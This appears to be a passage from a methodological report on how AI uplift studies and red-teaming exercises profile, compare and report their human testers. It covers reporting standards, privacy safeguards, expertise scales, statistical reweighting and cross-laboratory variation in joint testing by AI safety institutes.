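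The two groups look almost identical in background and years of experience, but the AI group was better at this kind of work from the start, scoring 1.4 points higher on the repair test. Random assignment would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, so the gap could be due to chance. But if each extra point on the test goes with 0.4 more repairs, the AI group would have repaired about 0.6 more flaws than the control group even if nobody had used AI.

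The profile shows this head start, but the raw difference between the groups still includes those 0.6 repairs until somebody adjusts for them. The profile also omits any trait the evaluator didn't think to measure, such as patience.

The evaluator also has to protect participants' privacy. Suppose one of the eight people from other fields was a former prison governor. Listing that occupation would identify the person to anyone who knew who had volunteered. Leaving the entry blank would not help if the table gave the group's total and every other count, because a reader could subtract to find the missing number. Merging small categories is safer, and she might set a minimum of five for any count of people's backgrounds. She can report smaller counts of people who left early, because readers need them to judge the trial and they reveal nothing about anyone's background. For test scores, she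 publishes averages and spreads but not the highest score, because it belongs to one person.

Each trait also gets its own row. With five traits at three levels each, there are 243 combinations, about six for every participant, so a table of combinations would single out many of them. But with separate rows, readers can't tell whether the people who did well on the repair test were also good at using AI, which an analyst may need to know before comparing this study with another.

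### What the reporting standards require

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* correctly states that STREAM explicitly excludes randomised trials of AI, although STREAM has several pages on them. According to its scope section, the standard is meant for chemical and biological benchmarks, and meeting it is not sufficient for an uplift study or a red-teaming exercise. Some of its 28 criteria may be unnecessary for those methods or need adapting. An appendix offers "provisional" recommendations for uplift studies, based on interviews with people who had run them, but these are not requirements.

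Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped to develop STREAM, read it the same way. When they scored published reports against it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they left out uplift studies and red-teaming.

The 28 criteria do cover two kinds of tester who contribute to benchmarks. For people who grade a model's answers, a report earns partial credit by giving their qualifications and affiliation, and full credit by also giving their number, how the developer recruited them and any training they had. For people who supply a human baseline, the minimum is their number, their field, and their education or experience. Full credit also requires the recruitment method and any likely bias in it. Separate criteria cover agreement between graders, and the time, resources and incentives that baseline participants had.

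For uplift studies, the appendix recommends defining "novice" and reporting participants' age, education, subject experience, experience with AI and any AI training. Several of the practitioners interviewed found it useful to collect cognitive or behavioural data through tests or questionnaires, but the reporting recommendations do not mention test results.

| Standard | Written for | What it covers about testers |
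|---|---|---|
| STREAM, main criteria | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Graders' and baseline participants' qualifications, number and recruitment; graders' training and agreement; baseline participants' time, resources and incentives |
| STREAM, appendix | Uplift studies (advice only) | Definition of a novice; recruitment, age, education, subject experience, AI experience and training |
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | Plans and results of clinical trials of AI | Expertise that users of the AI need |
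| Checklist by Wei and colleagues | Human baselines | Who the baseline represents, sample size, recruitment, incentives |
| *Human Evaluation Datasheet* | People's ratings of computer-generated language | Number, expert status, pay, recruitment, training, ties to the researchers |

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to CONSORT, a checklist for reporting medical trials. The participants in these trials are usually patients and the person using the AI is often a doctor, so the item on users' expertise is the one that concerns testers. It covers the level of expertise users need, which is less informative than the level they have. For example, two hospitals that both require a qualified radiologist may employ radiologists whose skill differs widely.

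Wei and colleagues (2025) designed their checklist for studies that compare models with people, and STREAM draws on it for its section on baselines. Shimorina and Belz (2022) developed the *Human Evaluation Datasheet* for language research, where the testers are usually judges. The framework *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds the training and quality control of judges to what an evaluation should report.

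A developer can satisfy STREAM without testing anybody's skill. STREAM's model answer for an expert baseline describes an imaginary panel of 15 scientists with PhDs and between 4 and 28 years of experience. The answer also identifies two of them as virologists and names the network that supplied them, which might be enough for a colleague to guess who they are. STREAM scores only the reporting, so a developer that disclosed using three economics graduates to grade virology answers could get full marks on the relevant criterion.

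### Points for expertise

Computer security has a scale of expertise that might replace vague words such as "expert". The Common Criteria are international rules for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Their evaluation method rates how demanding an attack is by adding points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment. Version 3.1 of the method, from 2017, has four levels of expertise.

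| Level | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Layman | No particular expertise | 0 |
| Proficient | Familiar with how this type of product handles security | 3 |
| Expert | Knows the underlying technology and how to devise new attacks | 6 |
| Multiple experts | Different steps need experts from different fields | 8 |

A 2022 edition has since replaced version 3.1, so an evaluator should check its values before using them.

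The points allow one resource to substitute for another. In version 3.1, an attack that takes a layman up to two months gets 0 points for expertise and 7 for time. One that takes an expert up to a week gets 6 for expertise and 1 for time. If the other factors are equal, the two attacks count as equally demanding.

This could carry over fairly naturally to red-teaming. A report that one proficient person broke a model's safeguards in four days would be more useful than a success rate alone. An uplift study could rate the same task with and without AI. If the task takes an expert without AI but only a proficient person with it, the expertise rating has fallen from 6 points to 3.

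The scale would also need some changes for use in AI evaluations. Each person would need more than one rating, because someone can be skilled at using AI without being an expert in the subject, or the reverse. RAND's highest-scoring team would have been laymen in biology and experts with language models. Evaluators would also need to tie the levels to trial tasks, since otherwise the same person could be rated "proficient" at one laboratory and "expert" at another. The points are conventions rather than measurements, so evaluators should not average them. A layman and an expert average 3 points, but they are unlikely to perform like two proficient people.

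An AI evaluator could adopt the four levels fairly soon, with a separate rating for AI skill and a trial task to mark each boundary between levels. The points would need testing. For example, researchers could check whether experts with a week do about as well as laymen with two months. AI may well have changed how much extra time a layman needs to match an expert.

### What developers disclose

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 23 criteria. Sixteen of the criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. Reporting on any single benchmark was much less complete. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one benchmark, and Google's met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for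 another.

Google's report compared Gemini with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on three more. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had answered a harder version of the test, which required them to find every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. A reader who saw only the two scores would have overestimated Gemini's performance relative to virologists.

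People also have to judge whether a report discloses something. For most benchmarks, two analysts scored the report separately and then discussed their disagreements with a third. The three settled the few that remained by majority vote. Reed and colleagues also invited the companies to object, but they still expect reasonable people to disagree with some of their ratings.

The three companies were among the most open at the time, and some others had published no report on their leading models or too little to assess. The comparison therefore probably makes the industry of early 2025 look better than it was. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have grown more detailed over time. Anthropic's reporting on its uplift trials fits this, at least in one respect, since its February 2025 system card left out the size of the groups and its May 2025 card gave it.

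Academic studies have similar gaps. Wei and colleagues applied their checklist to 115 published human baselines and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to compare people and AI reliably. STREAM adds that some model reports have claimed scores "above human average" without defining the group of humans used for comparison.

### Reasons for saying little

Developers have four main reasons to keep quiet about their testers, and they are not equally good.

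As with registered plans, security concerns can justify withholding a study's tasks, but they rarely justify withholding basic facts about its testers. The reason to withhold those facts is stronger when the testers have rare knowledge, because a profile that mentions former weapons scientists could help someone find and approach them.

Commercial secrecy might justify withholding how a company finds or trains good red-teamers, since a competitor could copy the method, but it hardly justifies withholding how many there were or how they scored on a test. A company may also leave out a profile of its red team to hide that the team was weak, because a weak team makes a model look safer.

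STREAM notes that safety teams often evaluate models and write reports under intense commercial pressure, which leaves them little time. But its developers wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many take only a few sentences. The profile of the 40 testers above fits in a nine-row table.

Privacy is the best reason to withhold details about testers. If only a few dozen people in a country have the relevant experience, their field, employer and length of service may identify them even without a name. Legal restrictions can shrink the pool further. One of STREAM's model answers imagines a developer whose questions fall under US export controls. The developer would have to recruit only "US persons" and wait 6 to 12 months for approvals, so it decides not to recruit people for a baseline.

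### Who sees the full record

STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of the public report if it gives those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Following this rule, Reed and colleagues counted a missing detail as reported if an independent body had vouched for it.

Two levels may be too few for information about testers. Outside researchers who want to reanalyse a study need more than group averages, but not names. An evaluator could add a third level for them.

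| Who has access | What they see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Group summaries, like those for the 40 testers |
| Researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement | One row per tester, with no names and with ages and years of experience in broad bands |
| An independent institute or auditor | The full record, including proof of qualifications and the original test answers |

A row at the middle level can still identify a tester after names are removed, because its details may fit only one person. The agreement should therefore forbid attempts to identify anyone, and an evaluator with only five experts might have to keep those experts' rows at the top level.

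The public statement also has to be specific, because otherwise a developer could meet the requirement by sending the institute a file that nobody reads. Readers learn almost nothing from "We have received details of the testers." They would learn more if the institute said it had checked that all the novices scored below a stated mark, and that they took the test before the evaluator assigned them to groups.

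### Who is competent to check

Under tiered access, the auditor's competence matters as much as the testers'. California has begun to regulate auditors, enacting two laws on independent assessment of AI in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 covers how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors.

From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered audit in the state without registering. It also sets a general competence requirement. The people assigned to an audit must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" to do it competently, including any specialised expertise, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law requires no examination, degree, certification or minimum experience, though auditors must list any relevant certifications they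 hold. Licensed accountants can satisfy the competence requirement by following their own profession's rules.

The word "collectively" is sensible, since a team auditing a biological evaluation needs a biologist, but not every member has to be one. However, the auditor initially decides what knowledge is necessary, and the state may only learn of a bad decision if somebody complains. The law lets the responsible agency adopt further standards of competence, so the requirement could become more definite before 2029.

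The law is also limited to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It would not cover an uplift study or red-teaming exercise outside such an audit, and the participants in an uplift study are not auditors in any case.

International standards cover tester competence more fully for conventional computer security than for AI. ISO/IEC 19896 sets competence requirements for people who test and evaluate security products, including those who apply the Common Criteria. ISO and IEC have also begun a project on AI red-teaming within their 42119 series on testing AI. Requirements written for security evaluators would need additions to suit AI red-teamers, because organisers may recruit some of them for their knowledge of medicine, a language or a community. In the meantime, California's agency could take the simpler step of asking auditors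 to profile their own staff, listing both their certificates and their scores on a shared trial task.

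## Comparing results from studies with different testers

The two institutes described earlier tested the same model on the same invented task, but the first reported an uplift of 17 points and the second reported 8. Novices made up 80% of the first institute's testers and 20% of the second's. If both institutes publish separate results for novices and experts, an analyst can estimate what each would have found with the same mix of testers.

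### Reweighting to a common mix

The analyst finds the AI's effect at each level of expertise, then averages those effects in the same proportions for both studies:

uplift = Σ P*(e) [E(Y | AI, e) − E(Y | no AI, e)].

Here e is a level of expertise, P*(e) is the share of people at that level in the common mix, and the two bracketed terms are the average results at that level with and without AI.

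In both studies, AI raises the success rate of novices from 10% to 30% and that of experts from 60% to 65%. In a group with equal numbers of each, the success rate would be 35% without AI and 47.5% with it. Both studies give the same uplift of 12.5 percentage points for this group, so the original gap between their results came entirely from the different mix of novices and experts the institutes recruited.

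Weighting novices and experts equally is only one option. Someone worried mainly about novices could weight them at 100% and get a 20-point gain from both studies, so the analyst should always report the mix next to the figure. To calculate a ratio, the analyst should reweight the success rates first and divide afterwards. AI multiplied novices' success rate by 3.00 and experts' by 1.08, which averages 2.04, but in the equal mix it raised the success rate from 35% to 47.5%, a factor of only 1.36.

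Reweighting lets the two studies estimate the same quantity, but it usually makes each result less precise. Suppose the first institute tested 200 people, half of them with AI. Only 40 were experts, but the common mix gives those 40 half the weight. The standard error rises from 5.8 points to 8.2, as if the institute had tested about half as many people. If the second institute's study was the same size, a gap of 20 points between the two reweighted results could still be due to chance.

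### What reweighting depends on

Both institutes have to define "novice" the same way. Suppose a quarter of the second institute's novices would count as experts at the first. The average gain among these novices is then 16.25 points instead of 20, and the second institute's reweighted uplift falls to 10.6 points. The institutes could avoid this by giving all testers the same test and using the same cut-off.

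Reweighting also requires each study to have enough people at every level. The eight-week laboratory trial recruited only novices, so its result can't be reweighted to represent a mixed group. Anthropic's groups of eight to ten people might have included only one or two at some levels, and how well those one or two happened to do could then strongly affect the reweighted result.

Reweighting may not remove the effect of an important difference between testers that nobody measured. In an earlier example, novices who had used chatbots for months gained 30 points and beginners gained 10. If the first institute happened to recruit only novices with months of chatbot use and the second only beginners, their reweighted uplifts would be 17.5 and 7.5 points. As before, the difference would not show in the control groups' scores.

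Reweighting corrects only for differences between testers. It would not make the RAND and OpenAI studies of biological planning comparable, because they differed in many other ways.

### Separate terms for testers, tasks and judges

When many testers attempt several tasks and different judges pass or fail their work, an analyst can estimate each influence separately with a statistical model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty − strictness + AI effect.

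P is the probability that the judge passes a piece of work. The model includes each tester's ability, each task's difficulty and each judge's strictness. The last term in the equation applies only when the tester has access to AI. The model uses the logarithm of the odds so that the terms can add up to any number while P stays between 0 and 1.

Without the AI term, this is a many-facet Rasch model. Georg Rasch modelled test results using the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty, and later researchers added other "facets", such as the judge's strictness. Exam boards can use the model to avoid penalising candidates who get a strict examiner. When judges give points instead of a pass or fail, the model has an extra term for each step up the scale.

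A judge's strictness can change the measured uplift even if the same judge scores everyone in a study. Suppose a tester's ability exactly matches a task's difficulty, and AI adds 1 to the log-odds of passing under any judge. A lenient judge with a strictness of 0 passes the tester's work 50% of the time without AI and 73% with it, an uplift of 23 percentage points. A strict judge with a strictness of 2 passes it 12% of the time without AI and 27% with it, an uplift of only 15 points.

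*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used a related model, with a term for each participant and "partial pooling", where the results for each task influence the estimates for the others. The AI group completed the three core tasks slightly less often than the control group, at 0.79 times its rate. The estimate from the model was nevertheless that AI multiplied the completion rate by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). This estimate is above 1 because the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Other reasonable models gave broadly similar pooled estimates but different ones for individual tasks. Anyone comparing this trial with another should therefore check that both figures are raw ratios or that both come from similar models.

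### Links between studies

A statistical model can separate the judges' strictness from the testers' ability only if the studies share some testers or judges. Suppose two laboratories set the same planning task, each with its own testers and judges. Laboratory A's plans average 6.4 points and laboratory B's average 5.0. B's testers may be less able, or its judges may be stricter. An analyst could raise the estimated ability of all B's testers and the estimated strictness of all B's judges by the same amount, and the model would fit the scores equally well. Collecting more data in the same way would not fix this, because the new scores would fit both explanations too.

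The laboratories can estimate how much of the 1.4-point gap comes from their judges by having both sets of judges score the same 30 plans. If B's judges score those plans 0.8 points lower on average, the testers account for only about 0.6 points of the gap. But if the difference between the two scores varies from plan to plan with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 0.8 has a standard error of 0.27 (1.5/√30). The remaining gap could be anything from almost nothing to more than a point, even before allowing for chance in who took part.

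Sharing judges is usually the easiest way to link studies, because laboratories can send each other written work to score. If they share tasks instead, an analyst can compare their testers on identical work, provided the scoring is also comparable. Sharing testers is harder, because people who attempt a task in one laboratory have already practised it before they attempt it in the next.

Evaluators can compare studies from different years by testing the older model again in the new study. Suppose a model raised testers' scores by 20 points last year, and a new model raises scores by 30 points this year. If the old model raises scores by 26 points with this year's testers, then 6 of the 10 points of apparent improvement came from something other than the new model, such as people's growing skill with AI.

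The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested ways to give studies more in common, including standard task libraries, common conventions for control groups, and fixed versions of models. But the owners of a task library would have to keep part of it private, because later testers could look up public tasks and developers could train models on them.

Giving each judge a single strictness term also treats them as equally strict about every topic. In Google DeepMind's STAR exercise, judges from the targeted group reported rule violations more often than other judges when rating hate speech, but barely more often when rating stereotypes. An analyst can let strictness vary by topic if the judges rate enough of the same conversations on each one. Even then, the model puts the judges on a common scale but doesn't show whose standard is right.

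### How much laboratories differ

Measurement science has a standard way of asking how closely laboratories' results should agree. Under ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, several laboratories measure identical samples by the same written method, and each repeats the measurement. The organisers then split the variation into two parts:

total variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance.

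In an uplift study, the identical sample would be a fixed model version and a fixed set of tasks. Each laboratory would recruit new testers every time it repeated the study. Differences in recruitment, training, supervision and judging would add to the variance between laboratories.

Suppose repeated studies in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the laboratories' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 6. A single result from a randomly chosen laboratory has a standard deviation of √(4² + 6²), or about 7.2 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two independent results is √2 times that of one result, and 95% of differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Two results from one laboratory may therefore differ by up to about 11 points through chance alone (1.96 × √2 × 4), and results from two laboratories by up to about 20 (1.96 × √2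 × 7.2). If uplift studies varied this much, the 9-point gap between 17 and 8 would need no special explanation.

The results of many real studies would vary more than this within a single laboratory. On the invented task, a study with equal numbers of novices and experts needs nearly 500 people to reach a standard error of 4 points. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 people, which would give a standard error of about 8.4 points. Two studies of that size in the same laboratory could easily differ by 20 points.

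Recruiting more testers at each laboratory reduces only the variation within laboratories. If each laboratory quadrupled its sample, the standard deviation within laboratories would fall from 4 points to 2, but the allowance for comparing two laboratories would fall only from 20 points to 17.5. Spreading the extra testers across more laboratories would help more, since an average across four laboratories of the original size would have a standard error of 3.6 points, compared with 6.3 for one laboratory four times as large.

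Estimating how much results vary between laboratories requires many laboratories. With only five, even if each one's long-run average were known exactly, a 95% confidence interval for the between-laboratory standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

### What the joint testing exercises found

Public bodies from nine countries and the European Union belong to NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members have run several joint tests since November 2024. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that is most informative about human judgement. It tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools.

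One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and annotators at the institutes labelled each attempt as a pass, a fail or "not applicable". Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same record of an agent's actions showed harm. Some also forced doubtful cases into a pass or fail, while others readily chose "not applicable".

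Such habits can noticeably change a score. Suppose 60 of the 156 attempts clearly pass, 80 clearly fail and 16 are doubtful. An annotator who passes the doubtful ones reports a pass rate of 49%, while one who marks them "not applicable" reports 38%. The second rate is lower because Seah and colleagues divided passes by all tasks, including those marked "not applicable".

The institutes mostly annotated their own languages, so the comparison between languages is partly a comparison between annotators. One agent's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages. Translation errors, technical failures, annotators' habits and the agent's own behaviour could have contributed to this spread. The comparison between the two agents is more reliable, because in each language the same institute judged both agents, and the same agent scored higher in all nine languages.

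Australia, Japan and Korea also checked Singapore's labels for the English tasks. Many-facet models require this kind of overlap. If annotators for every language independently scored the same sample of English attempts, analysts could use such a model to estimate how strict each group was.

The institutes also tried two language models as judges. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one model's ratings differed from the human annotators' about 23% of the time on average, and the other's about 28%. Both models were usually more lenient than the annotators, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Subtracting a fixed amount for leniency would therefore have made the results more accurate in most languages but less accurate in Chinese.

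Seah and colleagues recommend that institutes agree beforehand how to treat ambiguous tasks, such as one in which an agent sends someone's medical details to a doctor without removing the person's name. After feedback from the previous exercise, the organisers kept the automated verdicts out of the main annotation sheet so that the verdicts would not influence annotators. For the cybersecurity tests, which used no human participants, the institutes first ran the same baseline with the same settings, then varied one setting at a time.

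### One test in two laboratories

Singapore's and Korea's institutes later came closer to an ISO 5725 comparison. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that both tested the same three agents on the same 12 office and customer-service scenarios, using the same scoring criteria. Each institute built its own testing software. The table shows how often each agent completed a scenario correctly and without mishandling any data.

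| Scenarios | Agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six from Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Six from Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Six from Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Six from Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Six from Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Six from Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The two institutes' results differ by no more than five points in five of the six comparisons, but by 23 points for agent B. If the 60 runs behind each figure were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time in any one comparison, and about 6% of the time in at least one of six. These percentages are probably too high, because both institutes used the same fixed scenarios.

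The gap came from correctness rather than safety. In the scenarios where the institutes disagreed about agent B, it handled data safely in every Singapore run and in 98.3% of Korea's. Someone concerned only with leaks would have reached nearly the same conclusion from either institute's results. But the choice of the most capable agent might have depended on which institute ran the tests, because on Korea's scenarios, agent B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and agent A met the most in Korea's.

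The same language model played the user and judged the results at both institutes, so human testers did not cause these differences. The institutes did differ in how the agent talked to the simulated user, how they limited the length of a run, and whether some tools were real or imitations. Two laboratories can therefore get different results even without human participants, and matching testers alone would not make their uplift studies comparable. Human testers would probably add more variation.

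People checked the automated judge on a tenth of the runs and agreed with it on about 99% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 96% in Korea's, far more often than in the earlier exercise. Baek and colleagues had written narrow yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether an email disclosed any API keys (codes that give software access to a service), instead of asking whether it disclosed sensitive information. The narrower criteria may explain much of the increase in agreement, but the tasks and models had changed too.

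Some of the remaining disagreements again concerned "not applicable". In one run, the agent was supposed to remove sensitive details from a set of reports, but it read only their titles. The automated judge credited it with handling the data safely, while the human annotator said the run had not tested whether it could remove the details.

The network's first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), excludes human uplift studies, red-teaming and expert assessment, though it refers readers to RAND's advice on uplift studies. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will next focus particularly on agents' capabilities.

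Two of the guide's recommendations would still suit human studies. NAAIMES advises evaluators to use the same criteria and graders for all the outputs they compare, but to adapt prompts to each model when they want to see its best performance. Similarly, two uplift studies could share judges while each tailors its testers' training to the model they use. The guide also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

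### Exchanging testers

In the agent exercise, three institutes checked labels assigned by another institute, which is close to exchanging judges. Neither that exercise nor the one by Singapore and Korea had human participants to exchange. It is unclear whether any organisation has repeated another's uplift study with new testers.

METR and Anthropic have each compared groups of testers within their own studies, but neither comparison shows how much a result would change if another organisation did the recruiting, training and judging.

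Two laboratories could find out by swapping some of their testers. Each would recruit as usual, then randomly send half of its recruits through the other laboratory's version of the study. They might find these uplifts:

| | Laboratory A's procedure | Laboratory B's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A's recruits | 22 points | 19 points |
| B's recruits | 15 points | 12 points |

Without the swap, the laboratories would know only that A found 22 points and B found 12. The other two results show that 7 points of the gap came from the recruits and 3 from the procedure. Each combination of recruits and procedure needs its own control group, so the laboratories would have to recruit twice as many people as usual to keep the same precision in each. The design is practical for written or online tasks, but recruits could hardly move to another country for eight weeks of laboratory work.

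### What common comparisons need

The table lists what evaluators need for four common comparisons. All of them also need enough testers to distinguish a real difference from chance.

| Comparison | What it needs to be valid |
|---|---|
| Two models in one trial | Random assignment of testers to models; the same tasks and time limits; judges who do not know which model each person used |
| One model in two trials | The same model version, safeguards, tasks and control-group rules; results at each level of expertise, reweighted to one mix; some work scored by both sets of judges |
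| Results from two years | The older model tested again on the new testers; the same tasks, kept private in between; a record of which AI tools each control group could use |
| Two red teams | The same unchanged system, instructions and time; one set of judges who do not know which team made each attempt; the same rule for counting successes |
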